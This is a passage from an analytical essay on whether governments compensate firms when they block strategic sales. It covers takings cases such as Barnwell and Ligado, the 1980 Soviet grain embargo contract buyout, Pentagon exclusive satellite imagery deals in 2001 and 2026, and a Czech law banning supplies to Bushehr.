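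The other reason, the licensing law, is more persuasive. Allied-General knew when it began building that the Commission could refuse to let it operate, even because of a danger no one had yet foreseen. The judges would not assume that the government had promised to ignore new dangers, given "the novelty of nuclear fission" and its use in war. They dismissed the official encouragement as "jawboning", because no one had guaranteed the company a licence or signed a contract with it.

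Allied-General has some defense on this point, because the risk it accepted when it decided to continue in 1971, which the Justice Department emphasized, concerned the environmental review. Regulators began to examine the weapons problem closely only after the plant had been under construction for more than three years. Still, the company could have asked for a guarantee before it committed the money. Without one, it was betting that several administrations in a row would keep the same policy.

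The Atomic Energy Act requires just compensation if the Commission takes over a private nuclear plant and runs it. So the government would have owed Allied-General money if it had taken over Barnwell and run it, but it owed the company nothing for keeping the plant shut.

NL Industries, one step further removed, had even less chance of compensation. It had built an expensive fleet to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, and Carter's decision made the fleet useless. Nichols (1988), in *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States*, cited *Omnia* and held that losing a customer is not a taking. NL had also claimed that it had an implied contract with the government, and the trial court had deferred that claim.

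### Permits and promises

Arms importers have fared no better than Allied-General. In *Mitchell Arms* (1993), the Federal Circuit rejected the claim of a dealer who had expected to import assault rifles and sell them in the United States. According to a later court's summary in Syfert's *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States*, the dealer had no property in the expected sales because they depended on a government licence. In *B-West Imports* (1996), the Federal Circuit rejected the constitutional claims of importers who lost their permits after President Clinton banned arms and ammunition imports from China.

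The dealer in *Mitchell Arms* kept its rifles but lost the right to sell them in one market. An exporter without a licence is in much the same position, because it still owns its goods and can usually sell them elsewhere. Even a firm that wins at trial can lose on appeal if the government took no property interest that the law recognises. *American Pelagic Fishing Company, L.P. v. United States* (Schall, 2004) overturned an award of $37.3 million for this reason.

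The Supreme Court was more generous in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the government health, safety and environmental data in order to sell its pesticides, and officials could use the data when they considered a rival's application. The Court held that trade secrets in such data were property. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on when it had submitted them:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided | Could it claim a taking? |
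|---|---|---|
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Officials could not disclose data marked as trade secrets or use them for a rival's application. | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Officials could use and disclose data under stated conditions. | No, because Monsanto knew the conditions and received the right to sell in return |

The data were equally valuable to Monsanto in both periods, but its claim for the earlier years rested on a written promise of the kind that Allied-General lacked. Even so, the Court did not award Monsanto money, because the pesticide law had its own arbitration process for setting compensation, which Monsanto had to use before it could sue.

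### Ligado's claim

Ligado wanted to use its satellite frequencies for a wireless network on the ground as well. In April 2020, after a process that began in 2004, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave it permission to use three bands. The Commerce Department agency that represents federal users of radio had objected for years that the network could interfere with GPS. The FCC therefore made the licence conditional on, among other things, coordination with the Defense Department and other agencies. In January 2021, Congress added further conditions that gave the Defense Department still more influence over whether Ligado could start.

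Ligado never launched the network. It sued in October 2023, alleging that the Defense Department was using its frequencies and that the Defense and Commerce departments had refused to cooperate in meeting the conditions. According to GPS World, it also accused the government of a "multiyear misinformation and disparagement campaign". Reports put the claim at $39 billion (Advanced Television, *Ligado can sue US Government for $39bn*, 2024) or $40 billion (Wilson, *Claims Court Won't Toss $40B Ligado Spectrum Takings Case*, 2024), about 80 times what Allied-General asked for, without adjusting for inflation.

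The government asked the Court of Federal Claims to dismiss the case, but on 18 November 2024 Judge Edward Damich let most of it proceed. He accepted that a licence gives its holder no property right against the FCC, which issued it, but thought it could give one against other agencies. If so, the Defense Department's use of the frequencies might be a physical taking, much like occupying Ligado's land. He dismissed the claim over the 2021 law because he thought a licence creates no property right against Congress either.

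Oddly, under this distinction the government might owe Ligado billions of dollars because a department obstructed the network informally, but nothing if Congress had passed a law to stop it. Officials would have a reason to ask Congress for a ban, which might make the decision more public but would not reduce Ligado's loss.

The government appealed before trial, and Taranto (2026) ruled for the Federal Circuit in *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* on 9 March 2026. He agreed with Damich that the court could hear the case, and found that the departments had been acting within the general scope of their duties, which a takings claim requires. But he cancelled Damich's rulings on property and physical taking, and sent both questions back for the parties to argue in more detail. Ligado could therefore continue its lawsuit, but it had won no money, and no court had tested its allegations at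 trial.

Taranto did not say which side should win, but several of his points look bad for Ligado. The Communications Act lets licence holders use radio channels but expressly denies them ownership, and a licence creates no right beyond its own terms. In 1973 the Supreme Court read similar language in a law on grazing permits to mean that the permits created no property that the government had to pay for. The Communications Act's ban on transmitting without a licence also does not apply to the federal government, so the Defense Department may not have needed the FCC's permission to use the frequencies.

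Ligado calls its licence exclusive, which may mean only that the FCC has licensed nobody else for those frequencies at present. A right to keep others out would be much closer to ordinary property. Patent law states such a right expressly, but the licensing sections of the Communications Act that Taranto examined do not. He left open whether a company's large investment and the FCC's usual practice could establish one.

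Unlike Allied-General, Ligado says the government used the spectrum licensed to it instead of merely keeping it idle. If Ligado can prove this and establish a property right, it will have a much stronger argument than a company that officials have simply told not to sell. Its complaint about the departments' lack of cooperation is weaker, because Ligado accepted a licence that depended on their cooperation and, as Taranto noted, the FCC had not ordered them to give it.

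### What a stronger claim would need

Ligado relied on *International Paper* (1931), in which a paper manufacturer won compensation for losing its water supply during the war. The manufacturer had bought and leased rights to the water from a local power company. The government ordered the power company to cut off the supply and use the water to generate electricity for the war effort. Taranto pointed out that these rights came from state law, not a federal licence, and that the wording of the orders showed that the government meant to pay.

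*Omnia* had a different outcome, although the government had also redirected a supplier's output during a war. Omnia had only a contract to receive steel in the future, while International Paper already held the water rights. This suggests that a technology firm would have a much stronger claim if the government seized its finished machines than if it banned their export, even if the ban cost the firm more.

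| What helps a claimant | What defeats one |
|---|---|
| It owned the property without needing a federal licence. | It needed a licence to make the sale. |
| The government used or occupied the property. | The government only prevented a use. |
| A law or contract promised protection before the firm invested. | Officials encouraged the investment but promised nothing. |
| The restriction was new and hard to foresee. | The law already allowed officials to refuse on security grounds. |
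| Officials made a final decision. | The firm never asked for one. |

Most exporters of dual-use technology have several of the problems on the right. They usually know their products are subject to licensing, and the government rarely wants the goods for itself. A firm that expects to need compensation is therefore better off negotiating for it before investing, as Allied-General could have done while officials still wanted the plant. A contract could specify what triggers payment and how much is owed, so the firm would not have to prove that a lost licence was property.

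## The 1980 grain embargo: taking over exporters' contracts

American grain exporters received an offer of help within three days of losing their sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, whereas Ligado was still in court more than two years after it sued. Although grain is not dual-use technology, the case is relevant because President Carter stopped lawful private sales for strategic reasons and his administration then took over the exporters' contracts, worth about $2.4 billion. Auditors examined the payments in detail, so the evidence about windfalls is better than for SKF or Hagelin.

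### From embargo to rescue

Carter announced the embargo on 4 January in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He aimed it at Soviet livestock farming, which had come to depend on American feed, according to GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain* (1981). Carter still honoured a five-year agreement that let the Soviet Union buy 8 million tonnes of American wheat and corn a year, but Soviet buyers had ordered about 22 million tonnes for the year. The embargo therefore blocked about 14 million tonnes of wheat and corn, plus 1.1 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean products.

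Officials had less than a day to plan for the effects at home. At first they indicated that the exporters would have to sort out the cancelled contracts themselves. On Sunday 6 January the exporters asked for a meeting. They said they had already bought most of the grain or hedged it on the futures market. Without a Soviet buyer, they warned, they would have to dump it or cancel their purchases from farmers, and some would go bankrupt. They brought no documents to prove this, but the officials believed them. The next day Vice President Mondale announced that the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government body that supports farm prices, would take over the contracts.

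The government had already used its power to stop the sales, so it was not paying for the exporters' consent. The exporters had bargaining power because they could pass their losses on to farmers. The Agriculture Department's lawyers approved taking over the contracts only if farmers were the main beneficiaries.

GAO thought the quick decision was reasonable in the circumstances but doubted that it was the only option. The Corporation could have temporarily raised its support prices for wheat and corn to pre-embargo market levels, which might have removed the reason to dump grain. The department replied that this would have left the Corporation owning a lot of grain, and that support prices would have been hard to lower again. Officials had also feared that futures regulators, who limit speculative holdings, would force the exporters to sell. The regulators told GAO that they could have waived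 the limit.

### How the formula worked

By mid-February, 12 of the 14 exporters with Soviet contracts had signed an agreement with the Corporation. The other two had only small sales and disposed of the grain themselves. Another company joined in May, when the Corporation took on soybean meal and oil. In all it acquired 202 contracts for 14.4 million tonnes. For each one it owed the exporter:

payment = contract price ± adjustment for special Soviet terms − normal profit − gain on grain not yet bought + cost of delay

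The special terms covered items such as an insecticide that other customers did not want. The Corporation deducted the exporter's normal pre-tax profit because it had offered only to protect companies from losses. The next deduction applied to exporters that had sold grain to the Soviet Union before buying it, since they could now buy it at a lower price. The last item covered storage and interest when the Corporation postponed delivery.

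The Corporation then sold the contracts at weekly auctions between March and August 1980, accepting only bids near or above the market price. Exporters bought back 76 per cent of the tonnage they had originally sold.

Suppose an exporter had agreed to sell corn to the Soviet Union for $140 a tonne and had spent $139 a tonne buying and handling it. By the time of the auction, the market price is $122. The exporter buys back its contract for $122, and the Corporation pays it $17, the difference between $122 and the $139 it spent. The exporter then sells the corn to someone else for $122 and breaks even.

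Some members of Congress were suspicious when companies bought back their own contracts at much lower prices. As the example shows, the lower price was not in itself a windfall. The agreement barred exporters from cancelling their purchases from farmers, so they still had to pay the old, higher prices for their grain.

Unlike Constant and Linick, the grain exporters did not have to prove that anyone would have bought their goods. They had signed contracts at fixed prices, and the same grain had a market price every day.

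### What it cost

The figures below come from GAO's audit and include the cost of delay. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Commodity | Tonnes (millions) | Cost of contracts ($ millions) | Resale ($ millions) | Loss ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 8.93 | 1,343.9 | 1,088.1 | 255.8 |
| Wheat | 4.30 | 870.0 | 726.3 | 143.7 |
| Soybeans | 0.71 | 216.6 | 163.1 | 53.4 |
| Soybean meal | 0.40 | 101.5 | 80.8 | 20.7 |
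| Soybean oil | 0.03 | 19.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Total | 14.37 | 2,551.7 | 2,076.8 | 475.0 |

About $163 million of the loss, roughly a third, came from delay. The Corporation did not start selling the corn and wheat contracts until May, partly because officials could not agree on how far prices should recover first. Waiting may have kept prices down, because traders knew the government still had millions of tonnes to sell. A department memo in April warned that holding the wheat contracts until prices rose would be self-defeating.

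GAO also questioned the $75.5 million lost on soybeans and soybean products. The soybeans amounted to only 1.2 per cent of the 1979 crop, so dumping them on the market would have done farmers little harm. Officials answered that the purchase was needed to calm the market.

The takeover protected the exporters, but it did not reduce the amount of grain for sale, because the Corporation resold the contracts. The Corporation therefore spent another $978 million buying 8.3 million tonnes of wheat and corn from farmers and local grain stores. This spending was farm support rather than compensation for lost exports. The Corporation paid $56.7 million more than its own estimate of the market price, and a third of the wheat was of types the Soviet Union had not ordered.

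### The safeguards against windfalls

The Corporation held back 3 per cent of the contract price, about $70 million, until auditors had worked out the two deductions. The deduction for cheaper grain had a serious gap because it counted only gains on Soviet contracts, although exporters gained from falling prices on any grain they had sold but not yet bought. Corn in Chicago fell from $2.62 to $2.30 a bushel in the first week. A company that had already sold 100,000 tonnes of corn to Mexico and bought it at the end of that week would have kept about $1.3 million in extra profit.

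The department's Inspector General wanted to base the deduction on everything an exporter had sold but not yet bought on 4 January. The exporters objected that this figure depended on day-to-day trading and had nothing to do with their Soviet sales. They proposed to exempt any company whose purchases had matched its total sales on at least one day between its last Soviet contract and the embargo. The Corporation's board accepted their proposal.

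GAO sided with the Inspector General. That rule would have been somewhat one-sided, because the Corporation did not cover exporters' losses on grain they held for other customers. But the aim was to prevent bankruptcies and a collapse in prices, and a company profiting elsewhere from the embargo needed less help.

The deductions were small. By late June 1981 the Inspector General had reviewed contracts worth $1.7 billion and identified $4.8 million in normal profits and $470,000 in gains on cheaper grain. Together these came to about 0.3 per cent of the contract price, a tenth of what the Corporation had held back. Another $1.8 million was in dispute. At that rate, the final deductions would have reduced the $475 million loss by less than $10 million.

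Grain traders work on thin margins, but the accounting rules may also have helped them. A board of three accountants, one chosen by the exporters, took months to write the rules, which let companies subtract all their direct and indirect costs but did not define those costs. The delay also cost the Corporation money, because it owed interest on the funds it was holding. That interest had reached about $2.6 million by the end of May 1981.

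Nobody established whether the exporters as a group made a net gain. GAO did not audit their books, and it found no data showing whether their gains on the contracts they bought back were smaller or larger than their losses. It did find one clear overpayment, after which an exporter returned about $930,000.

### Where the Soviet Union found its grain

The Agriculture Department expected the embargo to cut Soviet grain imports by 9 million tonnes in the year to June 1980. Imports still reached a record 31 million tonnes. The department estimated that they would have reached 37 million without the embargo, which implies a cut of 6 million. The actual cut may have been smaller, because some officials thought Soviet ports and railways could handle only 32 to 36 million tonnes a year.

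The main exporting countries had met in Washington on 12 January and informally agreed to cooperate. Soviet buyers still replaced 5.7 million of the 12 million tonnes of American grain they lost that year:

- Private traders in Argentina supplied 2.1 million tonnes more than planned. Their government did not encourage the sales, but it did not stop them.
- Australia, Canada and the European Community supplied an extra 1.8 million, which American officials attributed to earlier sales and the normal leeway in contracts.
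- Countries that had not attended, including Sweden, Thailand and Turkey, supplied 1.8 million.

The Soviet Union replaced all the soybeans, drew on its grain reserves and imported a record 700,000 tonnes of meat. Its meat output fell by about 2 per cent in 1980, but consumption per person stayed the same. Some American grain probably also reached it through other countries. Investigators looked into 15 allegations of this but had proved none by the end of 1980, because grain is hard to trace once unloaded abroad.

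The State Department was more positive about the embargo's effect, saying that Soviet imports from October 1979 to September 1980 were 8 to 9 million tonnes below expectations. GAO preferred to measure the year ending in June because it matched the figures on animal feed, which the embargo was supposed to make scarce. The choice of period matters less for the following year, when the Agriculture Department expected Soviet imports to reach 34.5 million tonnes, about as much as the country could handle. Argentina alone would supply about 10 million. The CIA's *USSR* (1981) likewise concluded that other suppliers had substantially lessened the embargo's impact. However, the Soviet Union did have to pay more for its grain.

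Compensating American exporters could not prevent this substitution. The United States had made preclusive purchases abroad during the war but made none this time, and it had only an informal promise from its competitors. President Reagan lifted the embargo on 24 April 1981.

### Compensation for farmers

Many farmers blamed the embargo for low prices. Congress responded in December 1981 with a farm act that promised compensation for embargoes aimed specifically at farm goods, as the Economic Research Service's *Provisions of the Agriculture and Food Act of 1981* explains. Congress replaced that section in 1990 with the version now in the U.S. Code. The government must pay farmers if three conditions are met:

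- It restricts exports of a farm product to a country for reasons of national security or foreign policy.
- The restriction is not part of an embargo on all American exports to that country.
- In the year before, the country bought more than 3 per cent of American exports of the product.

The formula for farmers is much cruder than the one used for exporters in 1980. Farmers receive the difference between the market price in the 60 days after the embargo begins and the "parity" price, an official benchmark based on farmers' purchasing power in the early twentieth century. Parity is usually far above the market price. If parity is $6 a bushel and an embargo lowers the market price from $4.00 to $3.90, the farmer receives $2.10 a bushel for a loss of 10 cents. The law therefore overcompensates farmers, though the likely cost might deter a President from imposing an embargo.

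Congress added a second scheme in 1996. It requires the Agriculture Secretary to act if the United States alone suspends exports to a country and no other country with an interest in farm trade joins within 90 days. The Secretary can either pay farmers for the estimated fall in prices, which is a far better measure of their loss, or spend 90 per cent of the average yearly value of American farm exports to that country on export promotion or food aid. Either programme can last up to three fiscal years, but neither applies to a suspension caused by war or armed hostility. Had the scheme existed in 1980, other countries' informal cooperation that January might have been enough to rule out payment.

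Neither law entitles exporters to anything, but Congress did write GAO's advice into the U.S. Code for any future takeover of their contracts. Before buying the contracts, the Corporation must justify the purchase separately for each commodity and estimate what the exporters stand to gain and lose from the embargo. If the estimates are good, this would close the gap in the 1980 safeguards.

### Protection for existing contracts

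Exporters got a different kind of protection, often called contract sanctity, which limits the government's power to cancel sales they have already agreed to. Some European laws instead let officials revoke an export licence and pay for the resulting losses.

The Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985 barred the President from using foreign-policy controls to stop exports under existing contracts or licences. The President could still do so by certifying that a "breach of the peace" posed a serious and direct threat to American strategic interests, that stopping the exports would help remedy it, and that the controls would last only as long as the threat.

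The rule was weaker than it looked. It did not cover national security controls, though the same act barred such controls on farm goods. Roberts (1985), then a White House lawyer, pointed out in *JGR/Export Administration*, a file of memos on the bill, that the rule did not apply to controls under emergency powers either. The White House budget office added that the "breach of the peace" wording was broad enough to let the President break contracts when strategic interests were at risk.

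The 1985 rule is no longer in force. In 2018 Congress repealed almost all of the law that contained it, and the replacement law applies controls even to sales under existing contracts. Farm exporters kept a separate protection, which has been in the U.S. Code in its present form since 1990. Under it, the President may not stop a farm export if the exporter signed the contract before the suspension was announced and has to deliver within 270 days of the suspension.

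| Rule | Who benefits | Main exception | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment up to parity (1981, replaced 1990) | Farmers | Embargo on all exports to the country | In force |
| Payment for embargoes imposed alone (1996) | Farmers | War or armed hostility | In force |
| Protection of contracts from foreign-policy controls (1985) | Exporters of any goods | Certified breach of the peace | Repealed in 2018 |
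| Protection of farm contracts (1990) | Farm exporters | Declared war or national emergency | In force |

The 270-day rule would have covered every contract that the Corporation took over in 1980, since they all called for delivery by August. But Carter could have avoided the rule by declaring a national emergency. The law does not say that the emergency has to concern the country under embargo, and the United States almost always has a declared emergency in effect.

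## Satellite images of Afghanistan, 2001: buying exclusive rights instead of censoring

In the grain embargo, the government banned the sales and arranged the payments afterwards. In October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought two months of exclusive rights to satellite photographs of Afghanistan from Space Imaging, a Colorado company, although officials could have ordered the company to stop supplying them. During the war with Iran in 2026, American officials asked satellite companies to withhold images, apparently without paying them.

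### IKONOS and shutter control

Space Imaging launched its IKONOS satellite in 1999. It circled the Earth every 98 minutes, according to FAS's *Shadows of Tourists on the Mall*, and its sharpest images showed objects as small as about one metre across. Mark Brender, a company executive, said buyers could count the cars in a car park and tell their colour (Lumpkin, *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone*, 2001). American spy satellites could probably make out objects about ten centimetres across, but their pictures were secret. Space Imaging sold its pictures to newspapers and broadcasters for $500 each, according to RCFP's *U.S. military takes over satellite photos of Afghanistan* (2001). Top-quality images cost up to $200 per square kilometre.

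An American company needs a licence to operate such a satellite. Under a 1994 presidential directive, the Commerce Secretary could limit what licence holders photographed or distributed, for national security or foreign policy reasons. This power is known as shutter control. Rowberg (2002) warned in *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* that using shutter control could cause a company severe financial harm.

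The law gave the company little protection against that harm. The Commerce Secretary could make agencies reimburse a licence holder for technical changes they demanded on security grounds, but "not for anticipated profits". A takings claim would also have been weak, because Space Imaging, like the owners of the Barnwell nuclear plant, had invested under a licence that reserved the government's right to intervene.

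### The contract

The contract took effect on 7 October 2001, the day American air strikes began. The Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) paid Space Imaging $1,912,500 a month for exclusive rights, according to Aviation Week's *SHUTTER CONTROL*. Space Imaging promised that it would "not sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the images to anyone else. AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations* says the promise covered every IKONOS image of the region since 11 September. NIMA also bought all the satellite's time over Afghanistan and a second country, which NIMA did not name, according to Patterson's *For Their Eyes Only* (2001).

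The monthly fee does not seem to have covered the images. AFCEA describes a separate charge of $20 per square kilometre for images NIMA received, and UPI reported a minimum order of 10,000 square kilometres, or $200,000. The fee and the minimum order together come to about $2.1 million a month. This fits the figure of at least $2 million in The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky*, but NIMA refused to say what it had paid.

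Nobody appears to have calculated how much Space Imaging would lose by turning other customers away. The fee alone would have paid for 3,825 pictures a month at the press rate, probably far more than news organisations would have bought. Barbara Cochran, whose association of broadcast news directors protested against the deal, said journalists did not miss the images much because pictures that sharp were so new.

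But the fee also bought NIMA priority and a low price for images. At the $20 rate, the agency would have saved the whole fee, compared with the top retail price, once it had bought images of about 10,600 square kilometres in a month, less than 2 per cent of Afghanistan. A customer as large as NIMA probably never paid the top price, so it saved less. Even so, much of the fee paid for ordinary procurement, and the exclusivity may have cost little extra.

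On 5 November NIMA renewed the contract for 30 days, with the right to cancel at any time. It let the contract expire on 5 December but did not decide against another renewal until January 2002, when officials said that "the situation had changed" in Afghanistan (*News briefs* (2002)). In the meantime, NIMA said it would keep the images from the public until at least 5 January, so Space Imaging's customers had to wait at least a month after NIMA's last paid period ended.

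### Why the Pentagon paid

The government had never used shutter control, and the broadcasters' association had promised to challenge its first use in court. The challenge would have relied on the First Amendment's protection of the press. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning an order that stops publication in advance. Rowberg reports that some critics thought the government would have to prove that a restriction would save lives. They also disputed whether the 1992 law on satellite licences allowed restrictions for foreign policy reasons.

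Because the government used a contract, the press had no order to challenge, and the company had no reason to sue because it was being paid. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, complained that the government had imposed shutter control "without giving me or the newsmedia a legal basis for suing".

It is unclear how much legal risk this avoided. Rowberg expected a court challenge if officials used shutter control. But *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes the power as largely insulated from the First Amendment, because officials would be instructing a licensed company and not a news publisher. No court has settled the question. Even a lawsuit the government won could have distracted officials in October 2001 and forced them to explain in public what they wanted to hide.

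A contract was also quicker than shutter control, which required several cabinet members to agree. NIMA and Space Imaging had already been discussing a bulk purchase since August. John Copple, Space Imaging's chief executive, told AFCEA that his company had started the talks that led to the exclusive deal. By 1 October the company had noticed that NIMA was ordering huge volumes of images.

Because the IKONOS images were unclassified, American forces could share them with coalition partners and aid organisations without revealing what the spy satellites could do. Pilots could rehearse flights through Afghan valleys in simulators built from the images. IKONOS could also photograph less urgent targets, which left the military satellites free for more detailed work. The intelligence expert Jeffrey Richelson estimated that the deal gave the Pentagon about 15 per cent more imagery.

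Exclusive rights had another military use, because a series of new pictures of one airfield could have shown the Taliban where American forces were looking. But a NIMA spokesman said, "We didn't do it primarily to censor", and called the censorship "an additional benefit". If he was right, the Pentagon wanted the images for its own use, unlike most of what the Allies bought in preclusive purchases during the Second World War.

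Space Imaging needed the money because the American satellite-imaging industry had never made a profit and depended on federal customers. NIMA, for its part, said it could not afford as many commercial images as it wanted. A ban would have taken sales from a company the government wanted to keep in business. In January 2003 Space Imaging announced a contract for images from anywhere in the world, worth at least $120 million over three years, or $40 million a year (SpaceNews). The Afghan fee would have come to about $23 million if NIMA had paid it for a full year.

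### Censorship or an ordinary sale

Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, called the contract "a way of disguised censorship". Brender replied that it was "a sound business transaction — nothing more, nothing less", and that the government had needed more capacity.

Analysts could use independent images to check official claims about the war. Television stations broadcast Pentagon footage of an apparently successful attack on military jets at Kabul airport. Tim Brown of GlobalSecurity.org then found an IKONOS picture from 18 months earlier that showed the aircraft in exactly the same positions, and concluded that they were derelict cargo planes. Christopher Simpson, who describes this in Nieman Reports, also notes that Space Imaging had by then released only one before-and-after comparison from Afghanistan, with the Pentagon's approval. It showed an accurate strike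 on an airfield that left nearby homes undamaged.

Simpson also cites a more serious allegation. Duncan Campbell reported in the Guardian that officials decided to buy the rights on about 10 October and backdated the deal. News organisations had just tried to buy pictures of Daruta, where bombing had reportedly killed many civilians. Campbell's report is compatible with Copple's account, since the two sides could have been discussing a bulk purchase for weeks before the Daruta requests made exclusivity urgent. The timing alone does not prove that officials wanted to hide civilian deaths.

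Brender's reply is fair as far as the company is concerned, because businesses often sell exclusive rights. But unlike most buyers, the government also had the power to shut down the seller's trade. And the payment did not compensate the journalists who could no longer buy the pictures, or the aid organisations that hoped to use them to find displaced Afghans. A ban might have hurt the same people, but they could have asked a judge to review it.

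### Other suppliers

France dealt with its own satellite company more directly. Flight International reported that the French government had forbidden Spot Image to sell pictures of Afghanistan and had become the only customer for them. Spot's images, with a resolution of only 10 metres, showed much less detail than those from IKONOS. The ban may have had exceptions, since a NIMA official told AFCEA that the agency was doing "business as usual" with its suppliers, including Spot. France apparently bought images as well as banning their sale, but Flight International did not report how much the government paid or whether Spot lost money.

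With the French images off the market, few alternatives to IKONOS remained. ImageSat, a partly Israeli company, sold pictures with a resolution of 2.5 to 3 metres about two weeks after taking them. Russia had no imaging satellite in orbit after 10 October. The American company DigitalGlobe launched a satellite with a higher resolution than IKONOS on 18 October but did not expect it to be ready until mid-January. NIMA could therefore control almost all the best commercial images through one contract, but only for a few months.

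Rowberg warned that both shutter control and exclusive contracts would become less effective as foreign satellites multiplied. Exclusive rights from ten suppliers at the IKONOS rate would have cost about $19 million a month, which a government at war could easily afford. But the last company to sign could demand far more than the others, because the arrangement might fail if even one company kept selling its pictures elsewhere. A company owned or controlled by an unfriendly government might refuse any price.

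### The war with Iran, 2026

By 2026 the United States had several commercial imaging companies, and so did other countries. One American company, Planet Labs, operates more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land every day. In the first days of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, journalists used its pictures to show damage at American bases and to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people.

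Planet then began to delay its images. It first said it had decided to do so after talking to experts inside and outside government, but on 4 April it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images voluntarily (Shakil 2026, for Reuters). The details of the first three steps below come from CJR. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported the reopening in July, and Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, summarised a New York Times report on the restrictions in November.

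| Date (2026) | What Planet did |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days |
| 11 March | Extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld images indefinitely, back to 8 March, with exceptions case by case |
| Early July | Restored images of the Middle East |
| November | Was again, or still, restricting images at the government's request |

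The July reopening was probably partial. That month, Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) described newly released Planet images. But in October the image dealer Apollo Mapping told customers that it had been unable for six months to deliver sharp images of some areas, mainly in the Middle East, though these areas had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*). By November, however, restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon.

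Vantor, another large American supplier, also restricted images of parts of the Middle East but told Reuters that the government had not contacted it (The Jerusalem Post). This seems to conflict with Planet's statement that officials had asked every supplier. Officials may not have needed to ask Vantor, which has long reserved the right to limit access during conflicts. The US government did ask the European Union, which agreed in July to delay its Copernicus satellite images of the Gulf by 24 hours, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026).

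Press accounts of these restrictions mention no payment to Planet, Vantor or anyone else. Officials could have added money to an existing contract without announcing it, but they may not have needed to. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) says companies listen because "the American government is their biggest customer". American defence and intelligence work provides up to 59 per cent of some operators' revenue, according to *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026). Owen Young gave a similar reason in 1919 for General Electric's obedience to the Navy. Income from ordinary government work may offset some of the loss, but it isn't compensation for the withheld images.

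The request also avoided the limits on shutter control, much as the 2001 contract had. Under rules from 2020, a formal restriction must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The government had not formally used shutter control when CJR published its article in May, so nobody could test an indefinite hold over a whole region against that standard. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay was enough to stop Iran from using the pictures to choose targets. He suspected the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing stories about the war.

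For some customers, a delay can be almost as bad as a ban. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who uses satellite images, said the images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the two sides still dispute what happened. A news organisation has little reason to pay full price for a picture that arrives two weeks later.

The restrictions did little to keep such images from Iran. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used American commercial images, and several news organisations reported that Iran got pictures from China and targeting data from Russia. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying images. Iran also published its own satellite pictures of the damage it had done. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the Washington Post checked 109 of them against Copernicus images and counted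 at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites.

American companies may lose customers permanently as a result. Journalists bought pictures from the European company Airbus and from dealers in Australia, South Korea and Germany, and Kelevitch describes Gulf states seeking satellites that Washington cannot switch off. These losses could continue long after the restrictions ended, so a two-month contract like the one in 2001 would not cover them.

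The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government. Tighter rules would give officials more control over what those companies sell, but the space-policy expert Kevin O'Connell pointed out that China could easily supply its own pictures of the same places (NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026)).

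## Cancelled exports in Europe: Bushehr, the Mistral ships and German arms licences

The Czech, French and German governments wanted to stop exports that customers had already ordered under signed contracts. This was harder than the problem American officials faced in 2026, when they could ask satellite companies to hold back images without cancelling any particular sale. The Czech Republic banned the Bushehr sale by law and then argued with the exporter about money. France refunded the customer for the Mistral ships and left the shipbuilder to claim on its export insurance. Germany has a statute that promises compensation when officials revoke a licence for weapons, but in 2018 it stopped deliveries to Saudi Arabia without revoking the licences.

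### A Czech law against one sale

ZVVZ Milevsko, a Czech engineering company, had agreed to supply ventilation equipment for the nuclear power plant that Russian companies were building at Bushehr in Iran. The sale was worth $30 million and went through a Russian intermediary, according to the Voice of America report *CZECH-IRAN-NUCLEAR (L-ONLY)* (Kenclova, 2000). The United States and Britain feared that Iran would use the plant to help develop nuclear weapons and pressed the Czech government to stop the delivery.

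The Czech government first tried a decree, but the company's directors said they did not have to follow it, according to Struhárová and Bonarianto (2000) in *News Review for the Czech Republic*. On 23 February 2000 the cabinet therefore drafted a law that banned supplies to Bushehr and asked parliament to pass it quickly. Czech politicians wanted to act before the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, arrived in early March. The lower house approved the ban during her visit, with 128 of the 183 deputies present voting in favour.

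Compensation was discussed from the start. *The Iranian* had reported earlier that some business figures wanted payment for any contract lost to foreign pressure. On the day the cabinet drafted the ban, the industry minister, Miroslav Grégr, met the company and promised to cover about 75 per cent of the contract, according to Radio Prague's *News Thursday, FEBRUARY 24th, 2000* (2000). The draft law set penalties for breaking the ban but did not mention the promised money.

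The Senate sent the bill back with an amendment requiring the state to compensate Czech companies that had signed supply agreements before 1 March (Radio Prague's *News Friday, MARCH 17th, 2000* (2000)). On 4 April the lower house overrode the Senate, and the ban became Act No. 99/2000 without the amendment. The Communists, the only party to oppose the ban, were especially angry about the lost compensation and threatened to go to the Constitutional Court, according to Radio Prague's *News Thursday, APRIL 06th, 2000* (2000).

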